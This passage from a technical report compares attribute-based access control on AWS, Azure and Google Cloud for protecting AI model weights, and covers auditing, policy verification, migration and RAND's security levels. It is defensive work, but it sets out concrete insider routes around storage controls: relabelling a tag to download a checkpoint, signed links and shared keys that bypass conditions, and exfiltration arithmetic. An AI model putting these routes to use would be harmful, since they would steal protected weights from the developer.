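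Old versions accept new tags, but each version must be updated separately. If a checkpoint has 64 shards and Azure keeps three earlier versions of each, changing the checkpoint's sensitivity level takes 64 × 4 = 256 tag updates. If the script stops halfway, some versions will have the new level and others the old one. Storing each training run in its own container, and having the access policy check the container's name as well as the tags, would limit the harm from inconsistent tags.

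Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management lets people activate a powerful role for a few hours instead of holding it permanently. According to Microsoft, it doesn't support conditions that use principal attributes, such as a person's clearance. A company that uses it to grant temporary roles for level 3 files would therefore have to control clearance by deciding who is eligible for the role.

### Google Cloud: tags on buckets, groups for people

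In Google Cloud, an administrator has to define a tag's key and permitted values before anyone can use them, which prevents misspelt levels. Google also has bucket "labels", which look nearly identical to tags but have no effect on access, so recording "level = 3" as a label does not protect the bucket.

Tags apply to whole buckets and to the folders and cloud projects above them, but not to objects. Conditions can test whether a tag is present or has an exact value. They can't compare it by order, as Google Cloud's *Attribute reference for IAM Conditions* shows. Nor can an ordinary grant test a custom attribute of the requester such as clearance. The developer puts people into groups and writes a condition for each group:

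```
Grant:      Storage Object Viewer, to the group "clearance-2"
Condition:  resource.matchTag('123456789012/level', '0')
         || resource.matchTag('123456789012/level', '1')
         || resource.matchTag('123456789012/level', '2')
```

This combines role-based control for people with attribute-based control for files. Google Cloud allows access if any one grant permits it, so separate grants for clearance and project membership would admit anyone who qualified for either. To require both, the developer can grant access by clearance and then write a deny rule for each project that blocks everyone outside the project's group from buckets with the project's tag.

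Inheritance makes up for some of these limits. A bucket inherits the tags of the folder or organization above it unless somebody gives it a different value. Google recommends attaching a safe default to the whole organization, and for weights that default should be level = 3. A new bucket is then highly restricted until the security team changes its level, and if somebody later removes its tag, it returns to level 3. Neither AWS nor Azure has an equally simple way to restrict unlabeled resources by default.

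The defaults matter more here because Google allows tags on a bucket only after the bucket exists. Google Cloud can require tags at creation for virtual machines, disks and various other resources, but its documentation doesn't list storage buckets among them. According to the same documentation, tag changes usually take effect within two minutes but can take up to seven. In seven minutes, someone downloading at 2 gigabytes a second could copy 840 gigabytes of a checkpoint whose sensitivity level has just gone up.

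Google Cloud has more developed device checks than AWS or Azure. It defines them through access levels, which are named sets of requirements, such as that the company owns the laptop and that it has a screen lock. Conditions on a grant, where a developer would first look for such a check, can test access levels only for requests through Identity-Aware Proxy, a gateway to internal web applications and virtual machines. A direct download from storage doesn't go through that gateway, so these conditions can't check the device making it.

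The fictional developer can instead put a perimeter around the storage service. Google Cloud's *Context-aware access with ingress rules* includes an example that admits employees only from trusted devices. A perimeter applies to whole cloud projects regardless of their buckets' tags, so the developer would keep level 3 buckets in a separate project with the strictest perimeter.

Google also has attributes for AI agents. One identifies a requester as an agent, which lets a company limit which resources its agents may reach at all. Another applies to tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, and records whether a tool only reads data. The developer could let agents use read-only tools in Heron's storage and keep the others for people.

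Google offers object contexts for labeling single files. These are key-value pairs that, unlike Azure's index tags, stay with an object when someone copies or moves it. Google Cloud's *Object contexts* describes them as a way to classify and find data, and doesn't mention access conditions. A developer could store the full sensitivity label in an object context and have its own loading program check it.

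### The three compared

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can have a label | Buckets, access points and objects | Blobs | Buckets, and the folders and cloud projects above them |
| Smallest unit | One object, mainly for reading | One blob, unless the account has a hierarchical namespace | One bucket |
| Requester's attributes | Principal and session tags with one value each | Custom security attributes with one or more values | Membership of groups |
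| Comparison of levels | The policy lists the levels for each clearance | The person's record can list the levels | The policy lists the levels for each group |
| Device posture | Only through a session tag set at login | Not in storage conditions, only at sign-in | Not in storage conditions, but a perimeter can test it |
| Who may change a label | Anyone with permission to tag or untag the bucket or object | Anyone with permission to write index tags | Anyone with the Tag User role on both the tag value and the bucket |

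Azure is the best fit for individually labelled checkpoints, provided the developer avoids the hierarchical namespace. Google is better for a few large stores with strict defaults. AWS falls between them, and its session tags are the most direct way to bring facts from the company's own records into access decisions.

Protecting storage is not enough if the encryption keys or the model registry follow different rules. Google Cloud's *Services that support tags* lists the key management service, so a tag can also control access to the key needed to decrypt the weights. It also lists Artifact Registry, which holds software packages, but no model registry, so the developer would have to tag the cloud project that contains the registry and let the registry inherit the tag. AWS policies can test tags on encryption keys too. In AWS's SageMaker model registry, the versions of a model share the tags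 of their group, which is a poor fit for a checkpoint that needs its own label. Microsoft describes its conditions as generally available only for types of storage, so a developer on Azure needs ordinary roles for keys and registries and has to keep those roles in line with the tags by hand.

### Changing the tag to change the decision

Suppose a Heron engineer has clearance 1 and may edit tags, perhaps because the job includes tidying up storage. The engineer changes the checkpoint's level from 2 to 1, downloads it, and changes the level back to 2. The system has followed its policy at every step, and the final label doesn't show that the level was changed.

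In its security guidance, Microsoft tells customers who use tags in conditions to protect the tags too. In Azure, this means restricting the permission to write index tags. Microsoft recommends the Storage Blob Data Owner role for conditions that involve index tags because it includes the tag operations, but this advice can lead customers to grant the permission too widely, since a researcher with that role can relabel files as well as read them. Most researchers need only the reader role, and the labelling service can have a custom role that writes tags.

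The examples in AWS's guide to bucket tags show how easily the right to tag buckets can become the right to read them. One policy lets people create buckets, and change the tags of existing ones, if the request sets the project to "Trinity". The policy grants no read access, but someone who can also read every Trinity bucket could tag another team's bucket "Trinity" and then read it. AWS describes another policy as letting people change tags only on buckets that belong to their own project. The printed policy checks only that the request uses four approved tag keys, one of which is the project itself, and does not compare the projects. A developer that copied it without testing it would therefore not get the restriction AWS describes.

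Four defences reduce the risk, and they work best together.

The first is to separate the right to change labels from the right to use files. Google's design helps most, since attaching a tag requires the Tag User role on both the tag value and the bucket. The security team can keep that role for "level 1" to itself, so an engineer who fully controls Heron's buckets still can't attach the tag. In AWS, the developer gives the tagging permissions only to its labelling service. The right to change a requester's attributes needs the same care, because in Azure a person with the Attribute Assignment Administrator role can change Ana's clearance, and in Google Cloud the manager of a group can do so by adding her to the group.

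The second is to require a tag from the moment a file or bucket exists. If a program writes a checkpoint and tags it a minute later, the file has no label until then. Azure can require the tags in the same operation that writes the blob. The developer has to limit this condition to write operations that accept tags, or Azure will refuse all other writes. AWS can refuse to create a bucket without approved tags, and Google's inherited default has a similar effect.

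The third is a denial that covers the whole organization, which an administrator of one team's account can't remove. In AWS, a service control policy can stop everyone except the labelling service from tagging buckets, untagging them, or switching ABAC on or off. The exception should name the service's role, because if it admits anyone with the tag team = labelling, anyone who can edit users' tags can get around the policy. Service control policies don't apply to the organization's management account, so as few people as possible should have access to it.

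The fourth defence is an alert on every tag change that lowers a level or removes a project. AWS CloudTrail records who changed what, and a nightly comparison with the developer's registry, where a signature protects each label, would find tags that no longer match. The developer also needs the immediate alert because the comparison would miss a label that an engineer changed and restored before it ran. Even the alert may come too late, since the download can finish within minutes. Alerts are therefore useful mainly for identifying the culprit and deterring others, and the developer has to rely on the other three defences for prevention.

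### Older grants and signed links

Cloud permissions usually accumulate, so a new tag-based policy grants access to people who qualify without removing access that other policies already grant. Even a perfectly protected tag doesn't block a request that another policy allows. For example, the policy for clearance 2 doesn't admit Ana to a level 3 bucket, but AWS still lets her in if an old policy gives her group full access to storage.

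For this reason, the developer should write the label test as a denial, which in AWS overrides every grant. For level 2 buckets, the central part is:

```
"Effect": "Deny",
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals":    { "s3:BucketTag/level": "2" },
  "StringNotEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/clearance": ["2", "3"] }
}
```

Both tests must be true for the denial to apply, so it blocks anyone whose clearance is neither 2 nor 3, including people with no clearance tag. Levels 1 and 3 need similar statements, and a statement with the `Null` test covers buckets without a level. That statement would also block access to every other untagged bucket in the account, so model artifacts should have their own account.

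In Azure, a condition restricts only the role assignment it belongs to. Microsoft gives the example of a user who has the same role twice, once on a storage account with a condition and once on the whole subscription (the billing unit that contains the account) without one. The second assignment also covers the storage account, so the user has unrestricted access. An administrator who looks only at the storage account's own settings could easily miss this. Google Cloud's grants pass down in the same way, and Native, a security vendor, notes that its basic Owner, Editor and Viewer roles can't have conditions. A developer has to replace those roles before tags can limit the people who hold them.

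Signed links are harder to find than old roles, because they don't appear in any list of who has access. A signed link is a web address that contains proof of permission, so anyone who has it can download the file until the link expires. AWS and Google Cloud check the permissions of the identity that signed the link, so the tag rule tests the signer's clearance rather than the downloader's. If Ana signs a link to the Heron checkpoint and posts it in a company chat, colleagues with clearance 0 can use it from any laptop that the network rules allow.

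Azure has three types of storage access link, called shared access signatures, and role conditions apply to only one of them. A "user delegation" signature depends on the signer's role, so Azure evaluates the conditions. Account and service signatures can instead rely on the storage account's shared key, a master password for everything in the account, and Azure then doesn't evaluate the conditions. It also doesn't evaluate them when someone uses the key directly, or gets access through file-level access control lists in an account with a hierarchical namespace.

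An engineer with the shared key could create a link today that works until 2028. Neither raising the checkpoint to level 3 nor removing the engineer from Heron would affect the link. Switching off shared-key authorization for the account blocks both the key and the links that depend on it. It will also break any script that still logs in with the key, so the developer should first find these scripts in the storage logs and move them to proper identities.

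## What it takes to run, test and audit the system

An auditor at the fictional AI developer might begin by asking who can read the Heron checkpoint today. If an access control list protected the checkpoint, the auditor could read the names from it. An ABAC system has no such list, because it evaluates each request only when it arrives. Hu and colleagues call reviewing access before any request is made a "before the fact audit", and warn that ABAC may not handle it efficiently. To find everyone who can reach one object, its owner may have to simulate a request from every subject in the organisation.

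### Auditing access in advance

Suppose the developer has 3,000 subjects, 40,000 artifacts and six operations. The question about the Heron checkpoint takes 3,000 simulated requests, which a computer can finish in seconds. A complete audit is much larger:

3,000 subjects × 40,000 artifacts × 6 operations = 720 million combinations.

Most of these simulations repeat one another. The rules test only attributes, so two Heron researchers with clearance 2 get the same answer about the same file, and two files with the same label get the same answer for the same researcher. If the subjects have 150 different combinations of clearance, projects and maintainer status, and the artifacts have 80 different labels, the audit shrinks to

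150 × 80 × 6 = 72,000 combinations,

which is a ten-thousandth of the original number. The auditor then replaces each group that passes with the names of its members.

Grouping doesn't help with rules that depend on the individual, such as "the person who started a job may delete its output" or a rule that uses a personal risk score. The auditor has to simulate these separately for each person. The state of laptops and networks also changes during the day, but for the rule on reading weights, the auditor can assume a healthy laptop on the secure network, since neither condition can remove access. The result is a list of everyone who could read the checkpoint under the best conditions. An AI agent working for Ana gives her no extra access unless the security team has granted it a standing exemption, because its permissions otherwise never exceed hers.

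An audit of 72,000 combinations is small enough to run every night, and project leads need to see only the changes. If an edit to a rule gives 400 more people access to Heron's weights, Heron's lead will find out the next morning. The audit can't detect access that bypasses the decision point, such as through an old signed link.

*ABAC Lab* (Bui, Mauvais and colleagues, 2025) presents a free program that auditors can already use to list everyone with access to a resource, by naming the resource and leaving the subject blank. The program also charts the ten resources that the most users can reach. A level 3 checkpoint on that chart would need immediate attention.

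### How realistic the test policies are

ABAC Lab also includes five policies on which researchers can test their methods.

| Policy | Users | Resources | Rules | Permissions granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 21 | 16 | 6 | 43 |
| Project management | 19 | 40 | 5 | 101 |
| University | 22 | 34 | 10 | 168 |
| Workforce management | 353 | 250 | 28 | 15,858 |
| E-document | 500 | 300 | 25 | 32,961 |

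Earlier researchers wrote the three small policies by hand. The two larger ones come from case studies of software that companies sell. Bui and colleagues translated the companies' written requirements into rules, then generated users and resources at random, because organisations rarely share such data even in anonymous form. They excluded two Amazon datasets that other researchers have used. Neither came with a set of rules, and in one, some people with identical attributes had different permissions, a difference that no policy based on those attributes could reproduce.

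These policies only loosely resemble an AI developer's, so a method that does well on them may still fail on model weights. The largest has 150,000 user-resource pairs, while the fictional developer has 120 million. The project management policy is the closest in content because it covers employees and contractors who work on projects. The policy language can compare sets, so it can express the project clause of the reading rule. But Bui and colleagues left out conditions on time, so the policies can't be used to test a rule about the age of a device check. They also have no equivalent of a model that inherits its label from its training data.

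### Checking a policy for errors

The simplest way to test a rule is to send two requests for each limit, one that just meets it and one that just misses it. For the reading rule, one reader would have clearance at the file's level and the other would have clearance one level lower. For the limit on the age of a device check, one check would be 15 minutes old and the other 16. The developer should also test awkward cases, such as a laptop with no recorded state or a label with an empty project list. These tests take little effort, but they cover only the mistakes that someone thought of.

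A solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, can check a policy change against every possible request. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, supports this kind of check. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a compiler that turns the old and new policies into formulas, which the solver uses to look for a request that one policy allows and the other doesn't. If no such request exists, the policies are equivalent. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough that a program can always determine whether two policies are equivalent.

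On three sample applications in *Cedar* (2024), the check took between 45 and 134 milliseconds. In each application, the researchers replaced rules covering a list of operations with separate rules for each operation. This changed nothing until they added an operation that counted as a subtype of one on the list. Only the original rules covered the new operation, which a human reviewer could easily have missed. An AI developer could run the same check before each policy change to find out whether the new version lets anyone read a level 3 file that the old one protected. The check can't detect a wrong label, because it doesn't test whether the attributes are correct.

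Missing attributes are a hazard in Cedar, as they are in XACML. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, so a rule that forbids access from unhealthy laptops could be skipped when a laptop has no recorded state. Cedar's validator checks policies before use and rejects any rule that reads an optional attribute without first testing that it exists. The developer should therefore refuse to install any policy that fails validation.

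### Policies drafted by language models

In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 228 public software projects that use the policy languages Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the developers' own policies failed validation, depending on the language. These figures probably overstate the number of real mistakes in the rules. In one project with 75,000 GitHub stars, for example, the only fault was a missing configuration file.

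The researchers then had language models write new policies from each project's code, comments and documentation, without showing them the existing policy. When a draft failed validation, they gave the model the error message and had it try again. After these repairs, 99% to 100% of the drafts were valid.

A valid policy can still make the wrong decisions. To test for this, two other models read the same material and wrote sample requests with the expected answers. The new policies gave the expected answer in 98.2% to 99.6% of OpenFGA tests, 82.0% to 86.5% of Cedar tests and 76.3% to 80.2% of Rego tests. Mostofa and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of conditions each test depended on. About 82% of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. The rule for reading weights makes five comparisons, so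 it is closer to the tests with six or more conditions.

Some of the disagreements came from incorrect tests, since human reviewers judged only 91.5% to 96.9% of a sample of 390 tests to be correct. But even both models' tests combined left about a quarter of the Cedar rules unexercised. The scores also count wrongly granting access and wrongly denying it as equal errors, though for model weights, wrongly granting access is much worse.

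A language model can still produce a first draft and a set of tests in five minutes, for only $0.55 to $1.57 per project. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models easily write valid policies but need well-structured prompts to write precise ones. A person with authority over the policy should read every rule before it takes effect, and a solver should check each rule against the limits the developer never wants to cross.

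### Deriving rules from existing permissions

A developer that already has years of roles and access lists can try to derive attribute-based rules from them, which is called policy mining. The goal is to take the subjects, objects, attributes and existing permissions, and find the smallest set of rules that grants exactly those permissions. This problem is NP-complete, so practical programs look for a good set of rules that may not be the smallest.

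More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, tested whether general-purpose language models could infer access rules from a table of who may access what. They filled the tables using random rules, which they didn't show the models. On tables of 225 cells, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect with most prompts. All four combinations of model and prompt in the final round also did well at 1,000 cells, but results became erratic above 2,000. At 4,000 cells, only 23% of the permissions that Gemini 2.5 Pro's rules granted were correct, even with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers reran poor results and kept the better attempt, so a single try would have done worse.

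Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this, because only about 10% of cells in the larger tables were permissions, and a policy that refused everyone would be 90% accurate. Current models would probably do better than those of 2025, but a table for read access at the fictional developer has 120 million cells, far too many to put in a prompt. More and Sural note that an accuracy loss of 1% on 10,000 cells means about 100 exceptions to handle. The same loss on 120 million cells would mean about 1.2 million exceptions.

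It seems more promising to have a language model write code and let a conventional algorithm mine the logs for access rules. In *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026), a language model uses samples of an organisation's log files to write a program that reads them. A conventional algorithm then derives the rules, and a language model rewrites them in plain language for managers to check. The researchers tested the system on synthetic data.

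The managers' check is essential because mining copies old mistakes. If ten people who left Heron are still on its access lists, the mined rules may treat their access as intended. Rules mined from logs can also leave out intended access, because logs don't show permissions that nobody has used. The plain-language summary can leave something out too. A developer could test for this with the method in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), which used 587 AWS policies. A model explains a policy, a model that sees only the explanation rebuilds it, and a formal check compares the rebuilt policy with the original.

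### How long a decision takes

The time to evaluate a policy depends heavily on how the software searches the rules. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) measured a decision point that reads its rules one after another. They put the matching rule last, which is the worst case.

| Rules | Median time | Slowest 5% took at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 ms | 0.08 ms |
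| 100 | 0.40 ms | 0.84 ms |
| 1,000 | 3.1 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 5,000 | 17.2 ms | 108 ms |

Organising the rules avoids most of this growth. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) arranges rules in a tree that tests one attribute at each level, so the number of attributes limits the number of steps. With 1,000 rules, an average decision took 0.017 to 0.029 ms. Cedar can instead skip rules that name a different subject or object. In *Cedar*'s tests, the median decision about shared documents took 0.004 to 0.005 ms, compared with up to 0.22 ms for OpenFGA and 0.68 ms for Rego. The full audit of 720 million combinations would take one hour at 0.005 ms per decision, compared with 26 days at 3.1 ms.

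The Cedar tests already had all the data in memory. In practice, looking up attributes may take much longer than evaluating the rules. If the decision point makes five lookups of 5 ms each, one after another, Ana waits 25 ms for them, even though evaluating the rules takes a tiny fraction of a millisecond. Making the lookups at the same time would cut the wait to about 5 ms. Extra checks can take even longer. When Raghav and colleagues added a tool that searches text for personal data, the average decision took 2.4 seconds.

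Ana won't notice a 25 ms access check when she opens a checkpoint. Even if the checkpoint has 64 shards and the system checks each one, the checks add 1.6 seconds to a download that takes minutes. But a job that cleans a dataset of 2 million small files, one at a time, would spend 50,000 seconds, nearly 14 hours, waiting for access decisions.

One check at the start of the job would reduce the wait to 25 ms, but the job could keep reading files even if someone revoked its access an hour later. *RTS-ABAC* (2026), which concerns electrical substations, advises against reusing decisions based on attributes that change over time. A compromise is to check once for each label in the dataset and repeat the checks every 15 minutes. If the files have three labels and the job runs for ten hours, that requires 120 decisions, which take 3 seconds in total. The storage service still has to log each file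 the job reads, or an investigator will know only which files it could have read.

### When the system refuses the wrong person

Hu and colleagues call unexpected denials to people with critical work "inevitable". If the records are fully correct for 95% of the 3,000 subjects, as in the earlier estimate, about 150 subjects have at least one error in their records at any moment.

Suppose human resources confuses Ana with a colleague and the project database moves her from Heron to Kite. The next morning, she can't open her own checkpoint. Hu and colleagues recommend that people in critical roles be able to ask for an exception, reach someone with authority, or get equivalent information another way. The fictional developer gives Ana a reference number and sends the case to Heron's lead, who controls project membership. The support desk can see which clause failed but can't edit her record,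 because otherwise a thief could get access by persuading the desk. In the meantime, Ana can run her experiment on a server that returns only results, if her role there is still valid.

Software can find the cause of a refusal. In *EXTree*, each attribute has a score for how hard it is to change, and the program searches for the easiest change that would turn the refusal into a permission. On ABAC Lab's healthcare policy, the search took a small fraction of a millisecond. However, the suggestions can be strange. In the paper's main example, the system refuses a manager in human resources, and the suggested fix is to transfer the manager to the finance department.

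Chowdary and Sural's program lets an organisation hide sensitive conditions so that explanations don't help an attacker, but it can then explain fewer refusals. On one synthetic dataset, it could explain every refusal with 20% of the conditions hidden, about half with 50% hidden, and none with 70% hidden.

### Emergency exceptions

Some access refusals have to be resolved before the record behind them can be corrected. If Heron's main training run fails at 2 a.m. and the engineer on call doesn't belong to the project, the run's 4,000 processors sit idle at a cost of $8,000 an hour. The quickest fix is to add the engineer to Heron, but that gives them access to every Heron file at or below their clearance level. That access can also easily become permanent. If the developer grants five such exceptions a week and forgets to remove one in five, 52 will still be in place after a year.

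A safer exception is a separate record that names one person, one checkpoint, one operation, an approver, a reason and an end time, perhaps four hours later. The record has no effect at the decision point after that time, so exceptions don't accumulate when people forget to delete them, and a renewal needs a second approver. Four hours is still enough time to steal a checkpoint, so the exception should let the engineer restart the job on the research cluster but not download the weights. The security team should also count exceptions by cause, because if engineers need the same one every month, the rule probably needs to change.

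### Moving from roles to attributes

Hu and colleagues suggest introducing ABAC gradually, starting with objects that are well defined, controlled and documented. A developer that already uses roles could do this in four stages:

1. **Trial.** The new decision point evaluates every real request and logs its answer, but the roles still decide.
2. **Comparison.** The security team investigates each kind of disagreement.
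3. **Enforcement.** The new rules take effect for level 3 artifacts, then level 2, then the rest.
4. **Removal.** The team deletes the old roles, or keeps a few as an upper limit on what anyone can do.

In the second stage, if the roles permit a request and the new rule refuses it, either the roles allowed too much access or an attribute is wrong. If the roles refuse a request and the new rule permits it, the new policy may allow access it shouldn't, and the team should resolve the case before enforcing anything. A month with a million requests and a disagreement rate of 0.5% produces 5,000 cases, but grouping them by failed clause and attribute values may reduce them to a few dozen causes.

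The trial covers only requests people make during the month. It won't include a quarterly task that falls outside that month, or a file that the new policy exposes but nobody tries to open. The team should also run the advance audit under both systems and compare the results.

It makes sense to begin enforcement at Level 3, because a leak there would do the most harm and the level has relatively few users, so the team can call each of them if something goes wrong. During the transition, the developer can require both the old role and the new rule to permit a request, so that a mistake in the new policy can't widen access. The developer should avoid switching over during a major training run. Hu and colleagues point out that staff who are used to broad access will need an explanation of why they are losing it.

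### When a few roles are enough

Retiring the old system saves money, but maintaining attributes and policies may use up much of the savings. Hu and colleagues note that adapting existing applications is a separate expense from the authorization system itself. They want organisations to quantify the benefit of more precise control before committing to ABAC, which they say doesn't suit every access control problem.

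The fictional developer would gain little from full ABAC if it had only Heron and Kite, four levels and three operations. It would need at most 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 roles, and it could add two conditions, requiring a healthy device for all weights and the secure network for level 3. An auditor could read all the roles and conditions in an afternoon, and the developer wouldn't need a separate decision point.

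The case for attribute-based access control gets stronger as the developer adds projects and combines their data. Each new project can add 12 roles, and so can each combination of projects whose data goes into a shared model, because holding separate Heron and Kite roles shouldn't give someone access to a model that uses data from both. Once staff create roles faster than anyone can review them, the developer has a good reason to switch to attributes, but it should first fix its labels and personnel records if they aren't reliable.

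## What security guidance recommends and what AI developers disclose

Published guidance mostly recommends role-based access control first and attribute-based control later. RAND gives the most detailed version, putting role-based control at the second of its five security levels and attribute-based control at the third. These security levels are separate from the levels on a sensitivity label.

### RAND's five security levels

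RAND introduced the security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RAND's five classes of attacker in their 2026 report on research secrets.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Approximate size of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
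| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

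At security level 1, RAND asks for a small number of predefined roles and a log of who opened the weights. At level 2, companies may store the weights only on servers, and employees need a hardware key to reach them. Level 2 isn't designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

Security level 3 is where RAND's advice differs most from the fictional developer's rule for reading weights. If Ana passes all four clauses, that rule gives her the file. Under RAND's benchmark nobody gets the file, whatever their attributes, because anyone who can read the weights directly can copy them. Authorized staff have to work through one of three kinds of interface:

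- **Approved functions.** The security team checks each function for ways to extract the weights. One function might accept text and return only the model's answer. A function that returns a single weight on request looks harmless, but an engineer could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model.
- **Limited output.** Researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but only a little data can leave it.
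- **An isolated room.** Researchers have full access on a machine with no outside connections, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out.

For the second kind, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of a model's size, because compressed or partial copies can still be useful. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, which would take one researcher just over eight years to remove. With 50 accounts, RAND's example of a limit on quota holders, it would take two months. RAND also suggests keeping the total output below 1% of the model's size per year. That would be 10 gigabytes for everyone combined, so the overall limit has to take priority over the personal quotas.

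RAND also limits access to 100 people for the limited-output interface, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for copying the weights. An attribute-based rule can't enforce such a limit by itself, since it admits everyone who qualifies. If Heron grows from 15 researchers to 150, the same rule may let in ten times as many people. The developer could add an attribute such as "may copy weights", have the security team give it to no more than 20 people, and use its nightly audit to count who holds it.

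The experts disagreed strongly about these numbers. Some said weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Better interfaces make the choice easier, but RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so it would not run under the approved functions or the output limit without changes.

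### Where attributes come in

RAND's 2026 report, published on July 20, is more specific about ABAC. At security level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend role-based control, so that data owners can restrict access to the roles that need it. At level 3 they recommend ABAC, with role, project, compartment, location and device posture as example attributes. A user must have the required combination of attributes to open a file or enter a compartment. Formal sensitivity labels and filesystem tags are also at level 3, which makes sense because they provide attributes for the access rules to test.

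Each compartment also has a list of who may enter it and what each person may do there. Identity and access management software, which controls a company's accounts and permissions, enforces the list, so membership changes take effect automatically in every connected system. Like the fictional developer's project lists, this list supplies an attribute that the access rule tests.

To show how the levels differ in practice, the report gives the example of Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe performs with different kinds of data.

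1. At security level 1, she opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe. Anyone who steals any employee's password can do the same.
2. At level 2, she can't open the files. Her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary that leaves out the recipe.
3. At level 3, a researcher with access to the recipe's compartment prepares the summary and sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert because it is the first transfer between these two compartments.
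4. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy contains a unique marker that would identify it if it leaked.
5. At level 5, the two teams work in separate secure buildings, and she doesn't know who is on the other team.

The access rule blocks Dr. Chen at level 3, but she still gets the information she needs. An AI developer needs a similar arrangement for weights. If a colleague on Kite wants to know how well the Heron checkpoint writes code, someone on Heron can run the test and send the score.

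The report recommends ABAC for systems that hold research secrets, and treats protection for weights as a separate requirement that comes first. A company might reasonably choose security level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research secrets. The report therefore doesn't show that a single set of finished weights needs ABAC. The recommendation applies more directly to the configuration files and training notes that a research team keeps alongside the weights.

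### What the recommendations rest on

The 2026 benchmarks come mainly from expert opinion. Twenty specialists took part in a workshop in May 2025, half in person and half in writing. They rated how feasible each attack was and whether each defence would be adequate. The researchers then calculated "gap scores", which compare an attacker's perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defences, and adjusted the levels where the defences seemed too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts, searched the literature on past espionage and security failures, and asked for comments from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

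This is a sensible way to draw up a list of precautions, but it doesn't measure how many breaches those precautions prevent. Nobody compared companies that use ABAC with companies that use roles. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't rank the measures within a level, so a developer can't tell whether ABAC contributes more to security level 3 than banning USB drives does. They describe the benchmarks as a rough "center of mass" of expert judgment and warn against using them as a compliance checklist. The panel leaned heavily towards security, and only one participant was listed as an expert in AI research, although AI researchers would have to work under the restrictions.

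In their framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would probably need to protect a given secret from a given attacker, and leave the company to decide which secrets deserve that protection.

### Simpler guidance for a wider audience

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), written for developers of all kinds of AI system, provides a list of controls and a questionnaire for picking out the relevant ones. For model weights, RAND recommends "role-based and privilege-based controls", but not ABAC. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* also recommends using roles to decide who may start or change a training run, but it recommends clearance levels for sensitive data, so in practice the guide combines roles with a simple attribute test.

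A separate page of the guide, RAND's *Access Controls*, goes further. It repeats advice from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, to prefer attribute-based or relationship-based control over roles "where appropriate". Relationship-based control bases access on how a person is connected to a particular file. For example, Ana might be allowed to delete a checkpoint because she started the job that produced it. OWASP also recommends denying access by default, checking permission on every request, and writing automated tests for the access rules. These practices are useful with any method, so a developer that still relies on roles can adopt them immediately.

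*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published in April 2024, gives the clearest official preference for ABAC. To prevent unauthorized access to a model or tampering with it, the guidance recommends role-based control "or preferably" attribute-based control where feasible. It also recommends that administrators use multifactor authentication and specially secured computers. The agencies refer readers to this advice in later guidance on suppliers, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

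The main US document on training data is an information sheet that CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners released on May 22, 2025. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encouraged defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read it. Its advice includes classifying data by sensitivity and using access controls, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's version (2025) includes access controls among the measures for the stage at which a developer collects and processes data, which is early enough to label a dataset before anyone trains a model on it.

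None of this requires AI developers to use ABAC. The agencies' wording, "where feasible", also allows a small company to decide that a few well-maintained roles are enough.

### What developers have said in public

Some public statements describe controls a developer already uses, and others commit it to controls for future models. In June 2024 OpenAI said that it required approval from more than one person for access to the storage that held its research model weights, and that permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set time. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it required two people to authorize access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. These controls resemble RAND's, and an expiring permission is easy to express as an attribute with an end date.

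AI developers make most of their security commitments in safety frameworks. RAND cites Anthropic's September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's December 2023 Preparedness Framework as early examples of matching a model's risks to safety requirements. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's scale directly, recommending security roughly equivalent to levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model could do. Outsiders can learn from such commitments how strong the defences should be, but not which attributes the company checks when a researcher requests a checkpoint.

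When Anthropic adopted stricter security in May 2025, its policy put "sophisticated insiders" outside the standard's scope, meaning people who had lasting access to the systems that process model weights or could request it. RAND's security level 3, by contrast, is meant to withstand insiders. Two companies that both say they are secure against criminals may therefore offer quite different protection against their own staff.

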